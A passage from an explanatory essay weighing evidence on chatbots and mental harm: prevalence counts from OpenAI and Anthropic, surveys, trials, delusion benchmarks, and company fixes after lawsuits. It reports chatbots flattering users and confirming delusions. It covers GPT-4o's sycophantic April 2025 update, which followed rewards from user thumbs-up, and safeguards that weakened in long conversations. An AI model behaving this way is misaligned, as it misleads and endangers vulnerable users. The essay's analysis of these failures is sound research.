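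It would be more useful to compare the reports with the number of new cases we should expect. Estimates vary, but a common middle figure is that about 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 300,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would do so in a year, or nearly 6,000 a week, even if chatbots played no part. Some would be using ChatGPT as they became ill, and some would have delusions about it. Masley is therefore right that stories like these would appear even if chatbots were harmless. But the stories would look much the same if chatbots had also made several thousand more people ill.

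### What OpenAI counted

The October 2025 estimates mentioned earlier come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also gives shares of messages and a third category, emotional attachment:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
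| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row. If the shares had stayed the same, the first two rows would amount to about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week among 1.2 billion users. But OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review them, and applied them to real conversations. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a few false alarms per thousand people can outnumber the real cases.

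For example, suppose that 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that detects 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, it adds about 300 more. The company would report 700 people, or 0.07%, although more than 40% of them showed no such signs and the system missed 100 people who did. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the real ones.

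The figures describe what people wrote in one week and are not diagnoses. In *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, Landymore mentions the roughly 500,000 users with signs of psychosis alongside the deaths alleged in lawsuits, and calls these numbers "grim tolls". But users who were already ill count as casualties of ChatGPT only if it made them worse.

The figures are not evidence in OpenAI's defence either. The 24 million people with schizophrenia are about 0.3% of the world's population, four times the share of users OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania. This does not mean ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy, because most people with schizophrenia are not having an acute episode in any given week, and those who are may not describe it to a chatbot.

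The suicide figures also show how hard it is to predict a death from a conversation. If about 2,000 users die by suicide each week and 1.8 million write to ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent, then at most about 1 in 900 of those 1.8 million die that week, even if everyone who died was among them.

### What Claude wrote back

A user with delusions may turn up on any chatbot by chance, but chance does not explain why the chatbot agrees with the delusions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude did something similar in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Half of the research team worked at Anthropic.

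One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to false beliefs. "Severe" meant that Claude had confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. The stronger model gave this rating to 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

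The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They found these in 0.048% of conversations, including some with a moderate rating. They think the real share is higher, because users who act on a false belief may never come back and say so.

Claude mostly validated what users already believed, often emphatically, and less often invented false information. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. People may enjoy conversations that mislead them, so companies cannot rely on satisfaction scores to find the problem.

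The figures count conversations, so one person who talks to Claude every night can appear many times. Fabricated information need not involve a delusion. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level separates moderate from severe. No one can tell what the users would have believed without Claude.

The study is still better evidence than OpenAI's count for judging whether a chatbot contributes to harm, because it measures the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers calculate that the same rate would produce about 76,000 severe cases a day if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day.

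### What friends and doctors noticed

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count cases by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2025. He invited them without telling them the survey's subject, and 4,156 responded. He asked whether they, or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis.

Respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent was describing about 150 people, or 623,400 in total, which gives a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so he treated this as an annual rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. He tested the method by asking how many of the same people were called Michael or had an identical twin, and got close to the known rates for both.

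The check is clever, but it is much easier to know that a friend is called Michael than that he is psychotic. In 66 cases the description was clear enough to classify, and Alexander judged that 60 of them involved something like psychosis. Of those 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other major risk factors, and 16 had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal. Only six seemed to have become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. Counting only those six, a tenth of the 60, gives his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

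If the strict estimate applied to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, it would mean about 12,000 cases a year. That is about 4% of the 300,000 users expected to develop a psychotic disorder anyway, so even a large number of genuine cases could go unnoticed in ordinary health statistics. The estimate could be too high, because a friend may not know about earlier symptoms and some of the six might have become ill without a chatbot.

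*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the mental health notes of a medical centre in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, the search found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to have worsened. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers thought that chatbot use had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

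The Danish search of medical records described earlier gives a higher share, 38 of nearly 54,000 patients (0.07%), according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

| Who counted | What they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in one week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.076% |
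| Astral Codex Ten | People with signs of AI psychosis | About 623,000 acquaintances over about a year | 0.012% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to worsen | 215,712 mental health patients over more than three years | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |

The similar percentages are a coincidence. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, but their figure is a share of patients over three years, while the OpenAI estimate closest to it, 0.01%, is a share of messages in a week.

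Surveys that ask users directly produce far higher numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American teenagers, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Someone who has had hundreds of conversations could answer yes because of a single bad one, and teenagers may mean different things by "encouraged". The survey can't show how often chatbots do this, but it suggests that clinical and news reports may capture only a small part of the problem.

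### Whether chatbot users get worse

To find out whether chatbots change the rate of illness, researchers have to compare people who use them with similar people who do not. In a large survey by Perlis and colleagues, the odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher among daily AI users than among less frequent users, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. But each person took the survey only once. Depressed people may turn to AI more often, AI use may make people more depressed, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both.

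*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those heavily involved a year later had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. However, 63% of the original group had dropped out, the estimated effects were very small, and there was no comparison group of people who had never used companion chatbots. The follow-up survey also measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same point, so the study cannot show which came first.

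*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the social media posts of people before and after they began using companion chatbots with those of three comparison groups. Expressions of suicidal thoughts rose 28% to 52% more among the companion users, depending on the comparison group. The comparison helps to rule out trends that affected everyone, but some people may have sought a companion because a crisis was beginning. Posting about suicidal thoughts is also not the same as dying by suicide.

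Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), among the 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

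That is good evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot does not make the average person much lonelier, but it is almost no evidence about rare disasters. About half the participants used the chatbot, so a harm that affected 1 user in 1,000 would probably not have affected any of them.

A larger experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or a voice, but not how much people used it. Like a survey, then, the finding about heavy use can't show whether the use caused these differences.

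### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots may also prevent harm. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents use them for support in surveys of the German and British public and of American chatbot users. Even a small average benefit across that many people would be important.

The best-known evidence about suicide comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. PsyPost's *Can AI offer hope for loneliness and suicide mitigation among students* describes them as 30 people who credited it with stopping a suicide attempt, a stronger claim.

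Their accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of people who blame a chatbot. But a survey of current users leaves out people who stopped using the app because it upset them, and it can't include anyone who died. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* objects that the study omits years of reports from users who blamed Replika for mental health crises. We also can't know how many of the 30 would have recovered or found help elsewhere without Replika.

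Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had recently had mental health problems. About half had thought about suicide in the previous year. The conversations were often or very often helpful according to 74.8% of them, and often or very often harmful according to 3.0%. Among the 107 who considered it very important to stay safe from urges to harm themselves, 65 said AI helped them do this often or almost every time.

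People most often turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to burden someone else. Most (71.3%) were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, but 16.3% said AI was their only support, and most of that group had recently thought about suicide.

People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more harm and more dependence. Just over half of all participants had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital, 19 had. Their severe illness may have led to riskier conversations, so the chatbots did not necessarily make them ill. Still, the people most at risk seem to get the worst replies, and an average satisfaction score would hide this.

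*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports that studies of two chatbots designed for therapy, Woebot and Wysa, suggest benefits for depression and anxiety, but calls the evidence "preliminary and heterogeneous". In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a specialised chatbot to 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms. Depression and anxiety had fallen considerably after ten weeks, but the study had no control group, and people who join a study when they feel bad often improve anyway. The chatbot's maker, Slingshot AI, also took part in the research.

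Randomised trials have found that specialised chatbots reduce symptoms in people with mild or moderate illness. These trials did not test ordinary ChatGPT. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that they tend to exclude people who are acutely ill or at high risk, the group whose safety is most in dispute.

The evidence of benefit has much the same weaknesses as the evidence of harm. It is reasonable to think that chatbots comfort many distressed people, and plausible that they have prevented some suicides. Nobody has shown whether they prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

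### What would settle the net effect

The net effect is the number of deaths or illnesses that chatbots contribute to, minus the number they prevent. The ideal experiment would give a chatbot to half of a large group at random, withhold it from the other half and compare the outcomes. For suicide, such a trial would need an enormous number of people. A standard formula gives the number of deaths required for an 80% chance of detecting a change:

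deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln R)²

Here R is the suicide rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, and ln is the natural logarithm. The deaths are the total across both groups. With the world average of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the results are:

| Effect of the chatbot on suicide risk | Deaths needed | People to follow for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | About 65 | About 500,000 |
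| Raises it by 10% | About 3,500 | About 38 million |
| Raises it by 1% | About 317,000 | About 3.6 billion |

A trial that could detect a 1% rise in suicides would need three times as many people as ChatGPT has users. Recruiting people at higher risk would reduce the number needed, but researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a product they suspected was harmful.

A more realistic design is a trial among consenting adults who already use a chatbot and have recently had mental health care. Researchers would offer a random half of them a human alternative and help to stop using the chatbot for emotional support, while the rest continued as before. They would then use medical records to compare emergency visits for self-harm, psychiatric admissions and new diagnoses of psychosis, all of which are more common than suicide, over at least a year. A third group could use a version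 with stricter safeguards, to test whether these reduce harm without losing the benefits.

Researchers would need a separate study for deaths, comparing the conversations of users who died by suicide, over the preceding months, with those of living users of the same age, sex, country and psychiatric history. This would need far fewer people because it starts with the deaths. Its main weakness is that being in crisis may lead people to use chatbots more, so the study could not replace the trial.

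Researchers can link conversations to health information. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) matched people's scores on a depression questionnaire with their ChatGPT histories. A study of suicides would also need death records and, for many of the dead, permission from relatives or a court.

If chatbots prevented 30 deaths a week and contributed to 20, they would save ten lives a week on balance. Even a precise net figure would not show whether the company could have avoided those 20 deaths while still preventing the other 30. To find out, researchers would also have to compare different versions of the chatbot.

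## What companies changed after the harms, and what they left in place

Chatbot makers have changed their products repeatedly since the first deaths. The changes support Altman's argument for learning by deployment if the companies found faults through public use and fixed them promptly, but count against the companies if they knew about the faults and acted only when journalists and lawyers forced them to. The dates of the changes and tests comparing older and newer models help show which happened.

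### The update of April 2025

The best-documented fault is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

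The update did well in automated tests before its release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the staff who try out each new model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. No test in the approval process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

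OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached all users the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began to withdraw the update on Monday. The company says it was also monitoring usage that weekend, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have acted as fast without the complaints. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

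The withdrawal ended the extreme flattery after a few days but left GPT-4o's earlier, less conspicuous faults in place. OpenAI returned users to the version immediately before the update, which was probably the one Adam Raine was using when he died two weeks before the update. Adele Lopez also found that mystical chatbot groups had begun to spread after an earlier update, in March.

In its account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the problems were hard to measure. It also said it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

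### What changed, and when

The table gives the main changes in order, with the public events that came before them.

| Date | Change | What had already happened in public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to withdraw the GPT-4o update | Several days of complaints from users |
| Early August 2025 | ChatGPT starts to suggest breaks in long sessions | Months of press reports about delusions |
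| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raine lawsuit and Matthew Raine's Senate testimony |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress | The same |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | The Garcia lawsuit a year earlier and the Peralta lawsuit in September |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Raine's demand that it do so and seven more lawsuits |
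| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | About two dozen lawsuits, and one by the state of Florida |

Every change in the table came after public criticism. That doesn't prove the criticism caused them, because large product changes take months to prepare and OpenAI said some of this work was already under way. Some protections were older. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help.

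When OpenAI introduced the break reminders, it admitted that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" in rare cases. It admitted more in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, the day Adam Raine's parents sued. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that the filters meant to block dangerous replies had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

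OpenAI had planned to publish this after its next major update, but released it early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It wrote that it had learned "over time" about the weakness in long conversations, so it knew before the lawsuit, but it did not say how long before. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomed the admission but doubted the company's sincerity, citing its history of putting profit before safety.

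A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised to introduce parental controls within a month and to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can now receive safety notifications, which partly answers Matthew Raine's complaint that nobody had alerted his family. In 2026 OpenAI said it would also let users choose someone to be notified when they might need support. Both kinds of notification must be set up before a crisis, and Adam's parents did not know he was in one.

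### The October 2025 update

OpenAI said its 3 October update reduced replies that fell short of its own standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It compared the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often replies from the August and October versions of the model met the company's rules in tests. In difficult conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. It rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 87.4% to 93.3% for users expressing an intention to harm themselves.

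OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The results therefore make the old model look worse than it was in ordinary use. They probably also exaggerate the improvement, since a new model will usually do better on questions chosen because the old one failed them.

A comparison by clinicians is more persuasive. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found that the October model gave fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o: 39% fewer about psychosis and other mental health emergencies, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. In conversations about psychosis and other emergencies, the October model still gave about six undesirable replies for every ten from GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI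 ran the comparison itself.

The addendum also shows that OpenAI was slow to add tests for emotional reliance and delusions to its standard safety testing. In May 2025 the company noted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for approving releases. GPT-5 became the default model in August without the new tests. OpenAI made them standard only in October, after the August model got the poor scores above.

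OpenAI has continued to work on risks that build up during a conversation. It reported that safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, received short summaries of earlier warning signs. Progress is hard to track from the company's figures because it keeps revising its definitions and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

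### The retirement of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Matthew Raine asked the company in September to withdraw GPT-4o. It did so in February 2026, about six months after admitting that the model had failed to recognise delusions, but outside developers could still use the model in their own products.

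OpenAI had reasons for the delay. Some users depended on GPT-4o, and suddenly removing something a lonely person relies on may itself cause distress. The company also routed some sensitive conversations to safer models while GPT-4o remained available. But the users who insisted on keeping GPT-4o probably included many of those most attached to it, the group there was most reason to worry about.

### Separate rules for teenagers

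Character.AI went further than OpenAI, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It phased these out over the following month. Teenagers kept some other features, such as making stories with characters. The ban took full effect 13 months after Megan Garcia sued and two years after Juliana Peralta died. It removed the activity that the families said had harmed their children, instead of relying on the characters to respond better. Adults can still use the service as before.

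OpenAI still lets teenagers have open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, but in a separate version. The company says it automatically moves users into this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026), this version restricts content about suicide, self-harm and romance, and prevents the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings. A year earlier, researchers from a watchdog group posed as 13-year-olds and found that ChatGPT would write a suicide letter to their parents on request.

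Neither company's change would have helped Zane Shamblin, who was 23, or anyone whose age the software misjudges. Most of the people with delusions in the published cases were adults too.

### Whether newer models respond better

Outside researchers have compared how models reply to users who are delusional or in crisis. The earliest comparison, *The Psychogenic Machine*, put eight models through 16 scripted conversations and used another model to score the replies. On a scale from 0, for challenging a delusion, to 2, for endorsing it, GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42. Out of a possible six times per conversation, GPT-5 suggested professional or social support 3.75 times on average and GPT-4o 1.75 times. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on every measure and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. On average, the models did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or a harmful plan instead of stating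 it.

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the psychiatrist Elaine Shen and colleagues tested the ChatGPT website on 28 and 29 August 2025 with 79 statements that expressed psychotic ideas and 79 neutral ones of similar length. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. With GPT-4o, the odds of a worse rating were 14.15 times as high for a psychotic statement as for a neutral one. With GPT-5, they were 9.08 times as high. The margins of error overlap so much that the difference between the models could be due to chance.

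The free version of ChatGPT did much worse, with odds 43.37 times as high. The psychiatrist David Gratzer quotes an exchange in which a user claimed that a cosmic council had appointed them to guide humanity, and ChatGPT praised the calling and listed priorities for it. The test covered only single messages and predated the October update. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) points out that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026.

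In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbot models. Each user had one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, and an aim, such as getting permission to do something risky. Newer models were significantly safer than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 had the highest. The findings also suggested that reducing one kind of risk could increase another.

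The study later appeared in Nature Medicine, with an experiment in which the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation. The replies after it were safer, and the effect lasted for five more exchanges, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The University of Oxford cautions that the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

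In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues simulated conversations with 30 invented users based on 40 reported cases. They ran each user with and without a delusional belief to separate the effect of the delusion from that of distress. When the belief was present, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. Without the belief, every model stayed below 6%.

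When asked to assess the user's distress, the smaller models recognised it about equally often in both versions, but they were much less likely to suggest help in the version with a delusion. Those three models and Llama 3.3 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their makers can publish a better version but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

The most realistic test is *DelusionEval*, which replays the conversations of real users who came to harm. GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies in 32.3% of cases. The rate then rose to 50.3% for the later GPT-4o and fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%, and a version of Grok released in 2026 reached about 70%. GPT-5.4 discouraged users from harming themselves or others in 63.2% of the relevant replies, up from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Moore and colleagues had funding from OpenAI and Google.

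| Who tested | Measure (lower is better) | GPT-4o | Later OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Endorsement of delusions, from 0 to 2 | 1.08 | 0.42 (GPT-5) |
| Shen and colleagues | Odds of a worse-rated reply to a psychotic statement, relative to a neutral one | 14.15 | 9.08 (GPT-5) |
| Moore and colleagues | Share of replies that were delusional | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |
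| Aquilina and colleagues | Share of replies that confirmed a delusion | Not tested | Under 5% (GPT-5.5) |

The numbers in different rows are not comparable, but in the three tests that include GPT-4o, the later model did better, twice by a large margin. OpenAI's newer models are very probably safer for users with delusions than GPT-4o was. The evidence does not show that newer chatbots are safer in general, because Grok is an exception and GPT-4o was itself a step backwards.

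These tests all measure chatbots' replies, and none shows that fewer users have come to harm. Many of the Tennessee cases that Bergson and colleagues found came after the release of GPT-4o, but they say their study can't establish that the model was responsible.

### The case that companies corrected the faults

OpenAI withdrew the worst update within days, published an account of what had gone wrong, added tests that would have caught the problem and released models that outside researchers found to be much better. This is roughly how learning by deployment is supposed to work. The company also trained GPT-5 to encourage users to spend time with other people, against an apparent commercial interest. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025, described by The Decoder, had listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors.

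A defender of the companies could add that some of the delay was unavoidable. A model that treats every odd remark as a symptom would offend religious users and spoil fiction, and one that refuses to discuss suicide might leave some people with nobody to talk to. Weilnhammer and colleagues' finding that one safeguard can worsen another risk supports this argument. It takes time to work with clinicians and check that a remedy does not cause new harm.

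The main weakness in this case is that each company corrected only its own models. OpenAI published an account of its mistake in May 2025, but models that other companies released long afterwards still endorsed delusions in most of the replayed conversations. No system required other chatbot makers to learn from the mistake with GPT-4o. In aviation, by comparison, investigators publish the causes of a crash and regulators can require every airline to make the same repair.

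### The case that companies tolerated the faults

The release of the April update resembles the pattern that Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, the company's rules discouraged it, and some testers sensed something was wrong. But no public disaster had followed yet, and the numbers looked good. The weakness in long conversations may be a better example, because OpenAI had learned of it "over time" while people kept having such conversations every day.

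However, a single bad release does not establish the pattern. NASA accepted eroded seals on repeated flights, whereas OpenAI reversed the April release almost at once.

The term also fits poorly after August 2025. By then OpenAI knew that a family blamed ChatGPT for their son's death, and it had publicly described GPT-4o's faults, so it could no longer take the absence of disaster as reassurance. Keeping the model available for six more months looks more like a deliberate trade-off between the danger to some users and the wishes of others. People can reasonably disagree about whether that was justified, but it needs a different defence than an honest mistake would.

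### What evidence would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would be internal records of when staff first measured each fault. These records could show, for example, whether OpenAI discovered in mid-2025 that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and told the public quickly, or whether staff had measured this a year earlier and the company tolerated it. The lawsuits in San Francisco could make such records public.

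Records of release decisions would also help. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that testers' concerns could block a release even when the numbers looked good. Its files should show whether they have blocked one since, who made the decision, and whether managers have overruled testers again.

Judging by public dates, OpenAI began to withdraw the April update within four days, took about five months to make tests for emotional reliance standard, and retired GPT-4o six months after admitting its faults. Character.AI banned teenagers 13 months after the first lawsuit. Repairs were fastest when a fault annoyed nearly everyone and was easy to reverse, and slowest when it endangered a few people and the remedy would upset paying customers. Careful companies might show the same pattern, because harder problems take longer to fix, so the dates need to be read alongside the companies' internal records.

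Outsiders could also compare progress on harms that have and haven't made the news. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users include some with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whom a chatbot can harm by endlessly reassuring them. Few journalists or lawyers have taken up such cases. If new models improve as much for these users as for those with delusions or suicidal thoughts, the companies are probably looking for harm themselves, rather than responding to publicity, which would probably be the reason if only the kinds of cases that reached the newspapers and the courts improved.

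## What these harms say about more capable systems

When Anderson asked Altman on the TED stage why people had left OpenAI's safety team, Altman cited the company's track record. Anderson objected that the fear was about what more powerful systems would do. Altman can use the record to answer that fear only by inferring from weaker systems to stronger ones. Writers who treat the deaths and delusions as a warning about stronger systems make the same kind of inference but reach the opposite conclusion, and both inferences need premises that people seldom state.

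### Four years without a catastrophe

By December 2026 the public had used ChatGPT for four years without a catastrophe on the scale that AI safety laws address. Statisticians have a simple method, the rule of three, for working out how much comfort such a record gives. Suppose catastrophes arrive at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then:

chance of no catastrophe = e<sup>−λT</sup>

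The chance of seeing no catastrophe falls to 5% when λT reaches about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). Any rate above 3 ÷ T would have produced at least one catastrophe more than 95% of the time, so we can rule it out with 95% confidence. After four years without a catastrophe, the highest rate we can't rule out is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 a year.

At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next twelve months would be about 53%. The true rate may be much lower, because 0.75 is an upper limit and the record is consistent with any rate below it. The table gives the chance of four years without a catastrophe at several assumed rates.

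| Assumed rate of catastrophes | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| Two a year | 0.03% |
| 0.75 a year | 5% |
| One every two years | 14% |
| One every ten years | 67% |
| One every hundred years | 96% |

Chatbots have gone four years without causing a catastrophe, so anyone who predicted in 2022 that they would cause one or two a year was almost certainly wrong. Someone who expected one a decade has little reason to revise that estimate, because four years without a catastrophe are only about 1.4 times as likely at a rate of one a century as at one a decade.

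The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, describes two technologies that ran for years before their first major disaster. The first public passenger locomotive entered service in September 1825, and the first railway disaster with mass casualties came in May 1842, when a train to Paris derailed and at least fifty passengers died. Passenger flight began in 1908, and eleven years later an airliner bound for Milan broke up in the air, killing all twelve passengers. Early in 1842, a statistician could have estimated an upper limit of about 0.18 railway disasters a year. That limit would have been correct, since one disaster in 17 years is a rate of about 0.06, but nobody could have learned from it that the first disaster was months away.

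Goedecke chose these two examples, and the Milan flight would fall far short of California's threshold of more than fifty deaths, so they don't establish a typical waiting time. Someone defending the good-record claim could also object that early trains carried few people, whereas more than a billion people now use chatbots. Four years of chatbot use may represent far more experience than 17 years of early railways, in which case we should count conversations instead of years.

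### Counting conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude used 100 million conversations a day as a round number for a popular chatbot. At that rate, a chatbot would have 146 billion conversations in four years. If none of them led to a catastrophe, the rule of three would put a ceiling of 3 in 146 billion, or about 1 in 49 billion, on the chance of a catastrophe per conversation. This looks far lower than 0.75 a year.

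However, the next year would bring another 36.5 billion conversations, and at a risk of 1 in 49 billion each, the ceiling is still 0.75 catastrophes a year. Counting conversations instead of years adds no information about how soon to expect one. It can even raise the ceiling, because use has grown. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, and OpenAI's figure for September 2026 was 1.2 billion. If risk rises with use, the early years without a catastrophe count for less. If use over the four years averaged 40% of today's level, the record would be worth only 1.6 years at today's level, and the ceiling would rise to almost 2 a year.

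The ceiling of 1 in 49 billion is also valid only if each conversation is an independent trial, like a coin toss. Conversations with one chatbot are not independent, because they all run on the same model. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed the replies to hundreds of millions of people within two days. If a model version is either safe or dangerous, we should count versions rather than conversations. If a hypothetical 30 versions had caused no catastrophe, the ceiling on the chance that the next version would cause one would be about 10%. A person planning an attack might also spread the work over many conversations, so that no single conversation would look like a trial.

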